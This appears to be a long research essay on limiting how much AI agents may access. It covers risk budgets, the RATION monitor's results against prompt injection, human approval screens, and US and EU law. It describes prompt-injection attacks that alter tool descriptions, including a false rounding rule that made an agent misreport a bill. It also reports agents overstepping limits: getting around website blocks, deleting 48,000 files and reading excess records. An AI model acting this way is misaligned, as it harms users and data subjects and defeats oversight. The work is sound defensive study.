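Copying such a credential to ten sub-agents doesn't increase the limit, because there are still only 50 valid tags a day. The sub-agents need to avoid choosing the same numbers, so the parent could split the budget by assigning 1 to 5 to the first, 6 to 10 to the second, and so on.

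These credentials count uses, so the site would have to return one record per use or count a longer page as several uses. It also couldn't recognize when a person reads the same record twice, so it would count both readings. The limit depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential, and it wouldn't stop people from selling or lending theirs. If somebody collected the whole archive with borrowed credentials, the site couldn't trace them from the tags. A site that needs to identify the person responsible would have to use named accounts, or credentials that let a trusted third party reveal the holder's identity.

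## Setting the limit and responding when it is reached

Whoever keeps an agent's count also has to set the limit and decide what happens when the agent reaches it. So far, the retailer's limits have been round figures such as 20 customers or 100 records. A company could choose better limits by deciding how much damage it is willing to risk, or by looking at how much similar tasks have used. In the 2000s, security researchers tried to base access control on tolerable damage, but few organizations adopted this approach. RATION, Du and colleagues' system for agents, relies mainly on users' requests and past use.

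### How much loss is acceptable?

Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes a proposal for protecting classified information from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Officials would first decide how many secret documents the country could tolerate losing each year. The number has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. Agencies would then share information more widely until they reached that level of risk. JASON criticized the existing system for trying to minimize risk instead of sharing as much as possible within a tolerable maximum.

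The group also described what people do when restrictions are too tight. Military users treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised rules. Officials gave documents too low a classification to make them easier to carry between meetings. Employees whose agents keep reaching a limit might likewise run their tasks through an account with a higher limit.

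JASON wanted to assess the risk of each access instead of relying on a document's classification alone. The Washington Times (2004) quotes its example of a person with clearance who sees a document once on a secure screen, which is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy. The group suggested a tradable unit of risk, equal to letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for a day. However, it gave no method for working out how many units any other access should cost, as Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, point out. Their own method, which they developed at IBM and the Department of Defense, uses expected damage:

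risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorized disclosure

The system allows access if this risk is below a soft boundary and refuses it if the risk is above a hard boundary. Between the two, it allows access but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, and deducts the risk above the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. Cheng and colleagues compare the budget to a line of credit. The organization periodically reviews what each user achieved with the risk they took, and can raise or lower their budget. In one example, a hedge fund manager occasionally needs detailed research on a single stock. The budget lets the manager see that research without getting access to all of the firm's secrets. The firm can also move the boundaries, for instance to share more during a market crisis.

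Suppose the retailer sets the soft boundary at $10, the hard boundary at $1,000 and an employee's budget at $2,000. A strategy document would cost the company $40,000 if it leaked, and the probability of a leak is 1%, so the risk is $400. Each access costs the employee the $390 above the soft boundary, and the budget covers five. A customer's record would cost $200 if it leaked. At the same probability, its risk is $2, which is below the soft boundary, so reading it is free. Reading all 40,000 records is also free, although the expected damage is $80,000. Cheng and colleagues say that the organization's total risk always stays below the sum of its users' credit lines, but this can be true only of the risk that the system charges for. To limit bulk reading, the system would have to charge for small risks too.

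### Why the idea stayed mostly on paper

The probability of a leak is hard to estimate. Cheng and colleagues combine the chance that a person gives in to temptation, P1, with a measure of accidental disclosure, P2:

P = P1 + P2 − P1P2

They calculate P1 from a "temptation index", which rises with the sensitivity of the document and falls with the person's clearance. If each level of sensitivity represents ten times the damage of the level below, someone whose clearance is one level too low for a document has ten times the index of someone whose clearance just matches it. They acknowledge that turning the index into a probability involves guesswork, and argue that every access policy is a guess about the future. That is reasonable, but an administrator still has to defend the numbers when something goes wrong. The formula also describes human weaknesses, and in Cheng and colleagues' prototype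 it applied only to people, while programs followed fixed rules.

*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, which proposes weighing risk against operational need, lists other obstacles. The system would need current information on each user's trustworthiness and each computer's security, and would have to make decisions almost instantly. Somebody would have to translate policies into machine-readable form and resolve conflicts between them. The paper also predicts cultural and legal resistance to giving classified information to people without clearance, and a full version no earlier than 2016. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* adds that estimating the risk may take too long, and that a malicious user may do damage before any precautions take effect.

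Secrecy News noted that JASON had not considered how the existing system served agencies' political and bureaucratic interests. Du and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that conventional permissions worked well enough while the users were people. The practical obstacles may also be smaller for agents, since most of their actions pass through tools that can count them.

### How RATION chooses its numbers

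Du and colleagues present RATION as an adaptation of JASON's idea to agents, but it leaves out the hardest calculation, which is estimating the probability and cost of damage. It bases some limits on the user's request and others on what agents did in earlier runs.

Before any new task, a language model sorts past requests into categories, such as cancellations and refunds. For each category, the system lists every tool that agents used in past runs. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and of model tokens used. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the category's past runs, so with 100 runs it is the 95th lowest value. If a category has fewer than 20 runs, the threshold is the highest value seen.

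A language model assigns each request to a category and extracts any limits the user has stated. From "email the report to Alice, using at most two messages", it would extract Alice's address and a total limit of two messages. It isn't supposed to add any others. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest threshold found in any category, so the most unusual tasks get the loosest limits.

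A deterministic monitor checks each tool call before it goes through, using fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment. It treats the user's stated limits and the list of tools as hard limits and blocks any call that violates them. The thresholds from past runs are soft limits, and a call that exceeds one is paused for reconsideration or approval. In RATION, the monitor prompts the agent to reread the request and decide whether the call is necessary. It also raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value, so the call will usually go through if the agent proposes it again.

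A system like this measures how unusual a run is, not how harmful it is. If tickets normally take up to ten calls, an agent that reads 100 customers' records per call could read 1,000 customers' records before reaching that threshold. The limit on model tokens would probably pause the agent after the first page, which contains about 50,000 tokens, but not if a script saved the page straight to a file. Du and colleagues say companies can add their own measures. For the retailer, the obvious one is the number of distinct customers whose records the agent reads.

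### Fewer successful attacks

Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. They used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
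| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB, GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These are good results, because defences of this kind often block attacks by preventing the agent from doing its job. One alternative, which gives the agent a fixed set of tools chosen based on the request, reduced successful attacks on DTap to 11.2% but also cut the share of tasks completed under attack to 27.3%.

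The lowest attack rates, though, come from GPT-4.1, an older model that Du and colleagues used on AgentDyn and AgentDojo so that there would be attacks to prevent. Without any defence, GPT-5.4 fell for none of the attacks on AgentDyn and 0.2% of those on AgentDojo. DTap is therefore a better guide to what RATION adds to a newer model. Results vary widely across its 14 domains. In customer service, the closest to the retailer's case, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. In coding it fell from 69.7% to 35.3%, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 97.5% to 85.4%. The monitor has less to check when a tool accepts any command than when it has separate fields for a recipient and an amount.

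### What the cumulative limits contributed

Most of the improvement comes from checks on single actions. Du and colleagues switched on RATION's controls one layer at a time, using AgentDyn and the telecom part of DTap:

| Controls in use | DTap telecom: successful attacks | DTap telecom: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
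| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also totals, from the request | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits on totals, taken from the user's request, reduced successful attacks by 13.3 percentage points on AgentDyn and 2.5 on DTap, and they didn't reduce the share of tasks completed on AgentDyn. The AgentDyn result is the study's best evidence for quantitative permissions, and it concerns limits that the user stated.

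The thresholds from past runs are harder to assess. On DTap they prevented no further attacks. On AgentDyn they stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In 1,000 attacked runs, that would mean 45 fewer successful attacks and 63 fewer completed tasks. Each task figure has a margin of error of about four points, so chance may explain part of the drop. Five repeat runs of the full system averaged 58.5%, which suggests that some of the loss is real. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what the attacks could do. A company would probably accept it to prevent fraudulent payments but not to prevent unwanted calendar entries.

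The order in which Du and colleagues added the layers also affects the results, because each layer is credited only with stopping attacks that the earlier ones missed. The thresholds might look more useful if tested alone. Attacked runs on AgentDyn used more tool calls, changes and model tokens than the same tasks without an attack, so high counts can be a sign of an attack.

### Attackers who know the limits

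An attacker who knows about a threshold can try to stay below it. Du and colleagues ran three tests in which attackers had a description of RATION. In two of them, attackers also had up to 200 attempts per task to improve their planted text. Those attacks succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time on the telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's standard attacks. The third test used a single handwritten attack, which succeeded 0.6% of the time.

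Every time the two methods that learned from their attempts succeeded, it was by altering the tool descriptions the agent reads. In one case, the attacker added a false rule that bills are rounded up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right customer, found a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. It made the expected call the expected number of times, so no count could have revealed the problem. When the researchers restored the original tool descriptions before each run and let the attackers try again, both methods succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

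RATION may also help when there is no attacker. Du and colleagues tested it on two situations from *Agent Meltdowns* in which ordinary errors lead agents to search well beyond their task. When a web page was missing, GPT-5.4 acted unsafely in 10 of 12 runs without RATION and in none with it. When a site refused further requests, it acted unsafely in 2 of 18 runs without RATION and in none with it. With so few runs, the true rate of unsafe behavior with RATION when a page is missing could still be as high as about 20%.

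The agent completed all the corresponding tasks when there was no error, but that doesn't show whether it can still recover from an error by legitimate means. Jha and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they considered limiting the number of steps. RATION's pauses may harm recovery less than a fixed cutoff, because an agent that still needs another step can ask again.

### How often would ordinary runs reach a threshold?

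By definition, about 5% of ordinary runs exceed a 95th percentile. RATION has three such thresholds, so the share of runs it interrupts depends on how much the three groups overlap. If the same runs exceed all three, it is 5%. If no run exceeds more than one, it is 15%. If the three are unrelated, it is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

For a retailer with 1,000 tickets a day, that means 50 to 150 tickets are interrupted each day when nothing is wrong. An extra prompt to the agent is little trouble, but sending a person that many requests would be a serious burden.

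A threshold based on few runs is less reliable. If a category has nine past runs, the threshold is the highest of the nine. The next ordinary run is as likely as any of the other nine to be the highest, so it has about a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance doesn't fall to 5% until there are 19 past runs.

The choice of percentile made little difference in Du and colleagues' tests. On AgentDyn, 1.1% of attacks succeeded with thresholds at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the maximum. But AgentDyn has only about 20 tasks in each domain, and the researchers set a fifth of them aside each time they calculated thresholds. Dividing the remaining tasks into several categories probably left fewer than 20 runs in each, in which case the 95th percentile and the maximum are the same number. The test therefore provides little evidence about the difference between them.

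A company without past runs can generate some. Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent requests, ran an agent on them and calculated the limits from the results. The attack rate rose by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. But on ASB, the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%, probably because the invented requests didn't lead the agent to use the tools that the real ones needed.

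### A threshold that keeps moving

Because RATION raises a threshold by half after each pause, the threshold after k pauses is

original threshold × 1.5^k

The threshold rises by half at each pause, so after six pauses it is 11.4 times its original value. If the support agent's threshold starts at 20 calls, it rises to 30, 45, 68, 101, 152 and then 228. If the agent reads one customer's record per call and insists at each pause that it needs to continue, it can read all 40,000 records after 19 pauses. The pauses also become rarer as the agent does more, because each one raises the threshold by more than the last.

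This rule is a reasonable way to avoid repeatedly interrupting an agent that has a good reason to do more than usual. But it can't guarantee a maximum, so a company that needs one has to add a fixed limit. Past runs are a poor basis for that limit because they don't show how much damage the company could bear. JASON's approach is more useful. If the retailer decides it could tolerate exposing 100 customers in one incident, no agent should be able to exceed 100, however many times it asks. If one fault could affect all 50 copies of the agent at once, the copies would have to share that limit.

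### Yesterday's excess in today's limit

Thresholds calculated from past runs are also biased upward because agents already take more than they need. An agent that reads three customers' records on most tickets, when one would do, will get a limit of at least three.

RATION's list of tools is particularly prone to this, because one past use is enough to put a tool on the list. Suppose 1% of refund runs needlessly open a customer's saved cards. After 300 runs, the chance that at least one has done so is

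1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

From then on, every refund run is allowed to open saved cards. A longer history makes the thresholds more accurate but the list of permitted tools broader. The retailer could reduce this problem by permitting only tools that appear in at least, say, 5% of past runs, but it would then need another way to permit legitimate tools that are rarely needed. A better but slower method is to have people review a sample of runs and calculate limits from what the tasks needed. Without that review, each set of limits is based on the previous runs, including any excess use, and nothing in the process reduces that excess.

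### Block, pause, slow or narrow

Suppose the retailer's agent is searching for customers who were charged twice last Tuesday, and it reaches its limit of 100 records with half the payments still to check. The retailer could respond in several ways.

Blocking the next read is the only response that guarantees the limit. It suits harm that nobody can undo, such as disclosure or deletion, but it leaves the job unfinished. That is acceptable if the agent reports that its list is incomplete, but worse if the agent was moving orders between two systems and half are now in each. Agents may also try to get around a refusal, as GPT-5 often did in the *Agent Meltdowns* tests, so the block has to cover every tool that can reach the same records.

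Pausing to let the agent reconsider takes little time and could help when planted text has distracted it. It is less likely to help an agent that is honestly mistaken. The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files had misread where the test copy ended, and if asked to reconsider, it might well have confirmed that the deletions were necessary. The *OverAct* results suggest that the pause should require the agent to drop any call it can't justify, since just restating the request didn't help.

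Slowing the agent gives someone time to intervene. After its 100th record, the agent might get one new record every ten minutes, or at most 144 a day. This works only if the slowdown also alerts someone, because otherwise the agent eventually finishes whatever it was doing.

Narrowing the agent's access lets it continue with safer work. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*, Microsoft described controls of this kind on October 19, 2026. A company could let an agent keep reading data after it loses permission to change it, require a person's approval for important actions, or isolate or stop the agent when the risk is highest. The decision would depend on continuous risk assessment, using the agent's activity and signals from the company's devices, networks and cloud services. Microsoft presents this assessment as part of a common system for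 employees and agents. It is close to the approach described in *Risk-Adaptable Access Control*.

Which permission to withdraw depends on the harm. Taking away the right to change data would have stopped the deletion of the 48,000 files, but it would not stop an agent from copying customers' records. In that case, the retailer would do better to let the agent keep using the 100 records it has already opened, but withdraw its access to new ones and its ability to send data outside the company. The agent could then refund the customers it has found, and someone could decide separately whether to continue the search.

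### What people approve

Asking a person is the most flexible response, because a person may know, for example, that last Tuesday's fault affected thousands of customers. But people often approve things they shouldn't. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

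The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
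| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the usual prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Giving them more information accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Arranging that information around the actions' combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the two screens with the most information did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

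These violations involved what a file contained, not how much the agent had taken. A quantity should be easier to explain. The screen could show the reviewer that the agent has read 100 customers' records, that similar tasks usually need 20, and that the agent is requesting 50 more. However, nobody in the study judged a request like that.

The results probably overstate how well human reviewers would do in ordinary work, because half of the actions they saw were unsafe, while in ordinary work nearly all would be safe. Suppose the retailer sends a reviewer 150 paused tickets a day and only one is harmful. At the error rates for the best screen, the reviewer would refuse about 21 legitimate requests a day and still approve the harmful one about a quarter of the time. The reviewer would spend roughly 83 minutes a day deciding, and after weeks of harmless requests might well stop reading them.

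The evidence for this kind of fatigue comes mostly from older software. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that few people pay attention to permission screens when installing an app, and that people accept familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit. They also cite a study in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but made them overconfident. The sessions in their own study lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show how people respond after a thousand requests.

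Software can protect people's attention by handling the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks the data an agent used to build each file, and classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it automatically blocked both violations and unknown cases, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. A company could instead block only the violations automatically and send the unknown cases to a person.

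For quantities, the retailer could refuse any request above its hard limit and ask a person to review only those between the soft and hard limits. The reviewer's approval should cover a stated amount, such as 50 more records for this task. If it removes the limit or applies to later tasks, one hurried approval can undo the restriction.

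## How law and rules of conduct treat excessive use of valid access

Suppose the retailer never set a limit, and its support agent used a valid token to copy all 40,000 customers' records while answering one ticket. Existing laws differ on whether this is wrong. The main US computer-crime statute considers whether the user could enter that part of the system, regardless of how many records the user copied there. European data protection law lets a company use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, so the copying violates the law even if the agent's token covered every record.

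### One license plate or a thousand

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* describes Van Buren v. United States (2021) as the Supreme Court's first serious look at this law. The case involved a Georgia police officer who took money to look up a license plate using his department's computers, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. His login was valid, but the department allowed searches only for police work.

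The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the officer's search was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone who may obtain information for certain purposes doesn't violate the act by obtaining the same information for other purposes. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot access a system or an area within it. This is close to a binary permission. The officer made one search, but nothing in the test suggests that a thousand searches would have led to a different ruling.

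The majority objected that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens would be guilty, according to a passage quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*. The Court also objected that guilt would depend on whether an employer had phrased its policy as a restriction on use or on access. For example, a cap on quantity such as "Open no more than 20 customers' records a day" could be a rule about how staff use the database or about how much of it they may access.

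The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical or could also be a contract or a written policy. The answer could affect whether exceeding a quantitative limit is a crime. If the retailer's server refuses the 21st record and someone gets it anyway with a second token, that looks like going through a closed gate. If the limit appears only in a staff handbook, exceeding it probably isn't a federal crime. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy supports this view, since it tells prosecutors not to charge people with exceeding authorized access merely for breaching a contract or a website's terms of service.

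Van Buren settles only one question about one statute, so the retailer could still dismiss an employee who copied the customer list, or sue a supplier whose agent copied it in breach of a contract. The act has separate provisions on damage, which it defines to include making data or a system less available. Deliberately flooding a server with requests could therefore be a crime, although copying the same records slowly would not be.

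### Millions of journal articles

Quantity was central to a case that federal prosecutors brought ten years before Van Buren. In July 2011 they charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, with fraud and computer crimes for downloading about 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. Swartz had connected a laptop to the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where even visitors could read JSTOR's articles. Reading one article would have been unremarkable, but the laptop ran a script that downloaded them one after another, which JSTOR's terms prohibited. According to the indictment, the traffic impaired JSTOR's servers.

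The case against Swartz also involved evasion. JSTOR and MIT repeatedly blocked the laptop, and Swartz responded by changing its network addresses and later by connecting it inside a wiring closet. Under the gates test, evading the blocks would be a stronger basis for a charge than the number of articles he downloaded. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before the trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges, so nobody knows whether a court would have accepted either argument. The case shows what prosecutors were willing to charge, but it did not establish whether bulk downloading is a crime.

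An agent can create a similar situation without anyone planning it, as GPT-5 did in the *Agent Meltdowns* tests when it tried to get around a website's block. The computer-crime statute generally applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, so a user who asked for a dataset and never learned about the workaround would have a good defence, even though the site would still have lost the data.

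### 127 days of location records

The Supreme Court treated quantity differently in Carpenter v. United States (2018), a case about the government's power to collect records. Investigators in a series of robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's location history from phone companies without a warrant. It contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, about 101 a day. Earlier decisions had generally given people no constitutional protection for records they let a company keep, so the police could obtain them without a warrant.

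By five votes to four, the Court held that collecting this history was a search under the Fourth Amendment and generally required a warrant. A single location point might show only that someone was near a shop, but months of points can reveal a person's religion, friends and medical appointments. The phone-book problem is similar, because the collection is sensitive even if its entries are not. However, the majority also relied on how revealing location data is and how hard it is to avoid generating it, so the case doesn't establish that every large set of records deserves protection.

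The Court held that collecting seven days of records was a search, and declined to say whether a shorter period would be exempt. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, asked why the line should be seven days instead of ten, three or one. He pointed out that one of the phone companies had been ordered to produce seven days of records but had produced only two. The majority counted the days requested, like a Dogwood rule that adds up requested transfers instead of completed ones.

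Carpenter shows that a court can accept a numerical limit without deriving the exact number from a theory. The decision doesn't restrict the retailer's agent, because the Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private companies.

### No more data than the purpose needs

European law applies a quantitative standard directly to companies. The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Article 25 requires companies to build this principle into their default settings, which must limit how much data they collect, how extensively they process it, how long they keep it and who can access it.

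The regulation sets no fixed limit on the number of records a company may read, because the limit depends on the purpose. Reading 300 customers' records may be necessary to find everyone the shop charged twice, while reading two may be excessive for a single refund. Necessity also depends on the alternatives. One of the regulation's explanatory recitals says that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. If the support agent can ask a customer for her order number, the retailer may have trouble justifying a search through thousands of people's orders, though asking her might be unreasonable if it meant a day's delay.

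The EU's Court of Justice applied the principle to bulk collection in October 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems brought against Meta. It ruled that a social network may not combine and use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. The ruling covers both volume and breadth, but doesn't specify how many months of data or which types are acceptable.

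In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance for companies on agentic AI. It warns that agents may seek efficiency by using more data, context and memory than they need, according to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*. *OverAct* and *PrivacyPeek* measured roughly this behavior. The remedies include access policies, data catalogues and filtering, as Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* reports, along with retention periods and separate compartments for an agent's memory. apd.cat adds that a company could separate the compartments by case or by user. For the retailer, one compartment per ticket would stop the agent from gradually building a copy of the customer base in its memory.

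These measures mostly narrow what an agent can reach and involve little counting, but a company could use counts to show that it had complied. The guidance indicates that giving an agent more technical autonomy doesn't reduce a company's legal responsibility, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The retailer therefore couldn't excuse the copying by saying that the agent chose to do it. Breaching the minimisation principle can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

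### What the principal would have wanted

People have long hired others to act for them without writing down every limit. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, covers these relationships and calls the person who gives the authority the principal. (Saltzer and Schroeder used the same word for whoever makes a request to a computer.) Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct express or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The limits of this authority depend on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act.

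This standard can limit quantity without specifying a number. Suppose an office that uses ten boxes of paper a month tells its new manager to order more. The manager can reasonably choose the brand and pay for delivery, but ordering 5,000 boxes would exceed the manager's authority because they would last more than 40 years, even though the action, product and supplier are permissible. The standard also allows for new information. If the manager learns that the building's other tenants want to share the order, a larger one may be reasonable.

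The office may still have to pay for an order over the limit if its own conduct gave the supplier good reason to believe that the manager could place it. Agency law calls this apparent authority. A company that gives an AI agent an unlimited payment credential might face a similar argument from a seller who accepted the credential in good faith.

Strictly speaking, none of this applies to an AI agent. The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it is not a person, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the retailer itself read the 40,000 records, using software.

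Two decisions from 2024 dealt with responsibility for automated systems, but neither addressed how much of a permitted action is too much. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software for screening job applicants, was acting as the employers' agent.

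Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to analyse how much discretion AI agents should have and how loyal they are to users. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems should be judged by objective standards of conduct, and that the people and companies that use them should be held responsible. An objective standard suits cases where an agent reads too much quite well, because a court could ask how much a reasonable agent would have read to process one refund without deciding what the software believed.

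### Advice for people who use agents

On October 27, 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published ten pieces of advice for users of AI assistants and agents. *Asistentes y agentes de IA* tells them to limit the access they grant. Where the service allows it, they should let the agent open one folder or calendar instead of the whole account, and let it read but require approval before it changes or deletes anything.

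The AEPD advises users to tell the agent whom it may write to, how much it may spend, what it must not touch and when it must stop and ask. It also advises them to begin with small, reversible tasks. Spending is the only numerical limit in these instructions. The AEPD doesn't suggest limiting how many messages an agent may send or how many files it may open, although an instruction such as "no more than two emails" would be just as easy to write.

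In its advice on memory, the authority makes a point much like the one in Carpenter, that many trivial facts collected over months end up describing a person's life. It also reminds users that their mailboxes and contact lists contain information about people who never chose to interact with the AI, and that the user's permission doesn't allow unrestricted use of that information. This is a good reason to count the distinct people whose information an agent accesses, even when the agent works for only one user.

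The AEPD warns that limits written into an instruction guide the agent but don't replace permissions and confirmations. That fits the experiments in which agents could see their team's running total and most teams still exceeded the limit. The user therefore needs products that can enforce a limit. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) lists what the AEPD wants providers to offer, including permissions that users can understand, confirmation settings for high-impact actions, an activity history and an immediate stop. The list doesn't include a cap on volume. A user who checked the activity history could see that an agent had opened 3,000 messages, but a user who didn't check it could miss this.

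### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's public rules, the *Model Spec*, is unusually specific about quantity. The model and the user must share a clear "scope of autonomy", which covers the side effects the user will accept, such as "time or money spent, or data or access required". The *Model Spec* suggests recording the scope in fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

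In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and checks both with the user. This is a practical way to get a number from someone who hadn't thought of one. The suggested record has no field for the number of records read or people affected, so a limit on either would have to go in the free-text field.

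The rules also require sub-agents to operate under the same scope, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they share one $4,000 budget or have $4,000 each. The second reading would multiply the limit, as the earlier example of the 111 agents showed. The rules forbid creating sub-agents without explicit authorization, which reduces the danger but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

Within the agreed scope, the 2025 version requires the model to minimize side effects and keep each action "proportionate to the established objectives". Even generating tokens counts as a possible side effect, since it can use up the user's time and money. A separate rule forbids the model from pursuing computing power, data or credentials as a goal of its own. The proportionality requirement resembles the GDPR's necessity test, but the model applies it to its own actions as it works.

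OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Minimizing harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One foreseeable consequence of an agent reading a whole customer database is a larger leak if someone later breaks into the agent's memory.

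*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a changelog entry that moves the rule on side effects from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports a view that it may make no practical difference, given what users could already do. A user who can authorize a wider scope can already authorize more side effects. The new version also prohibits models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. A model that followed this rule would not start sub-agents to multiply its allowance.

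Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 21, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. It relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. The standards it takes from conscientious professional work include staying within the scope of what Claude has been asked and authorized to do, and handling access responsibly. These standards resemble the Restatement's approach. Both can cover situations nobody foresaw, but a monitor can't check compliance with either by comparing two numbers.

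Neither document can guarantee that agents stay within a limit. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In the *OverAct* tests, telling agents to access only the minimum data necessary reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it.

### How web crawlers treat a request to slow down

Web crawlers are programs that search engines and AI companies use to collect pages. Since the 1990s, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. The formal standard, published in 2022, covers only whether a crawler may fetch a page, and it states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Some owners add a line called Crawl-delay to ask crawlers to wait a certain number of seconds between requests. Support for it is optional, and Bing follows it while Google ignores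 it.

A crawl-delay of ten seconds lets a crawler fetch 8,640 pages a day, so it could copy a site of 40,000 pages in less than five days. Crawl-delay therefore protects the server but does almost nothing to limit how much a crawler takes.

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Taein Kim, Karstan Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt instructions on their university's websites and followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The study covers only one institution, and bots that hide their identity are harder to assess and may well behave worse. Its results suggest that crawlers are most likely to obey voluntary limits that barely restrict them, and such limits give a site little protection.

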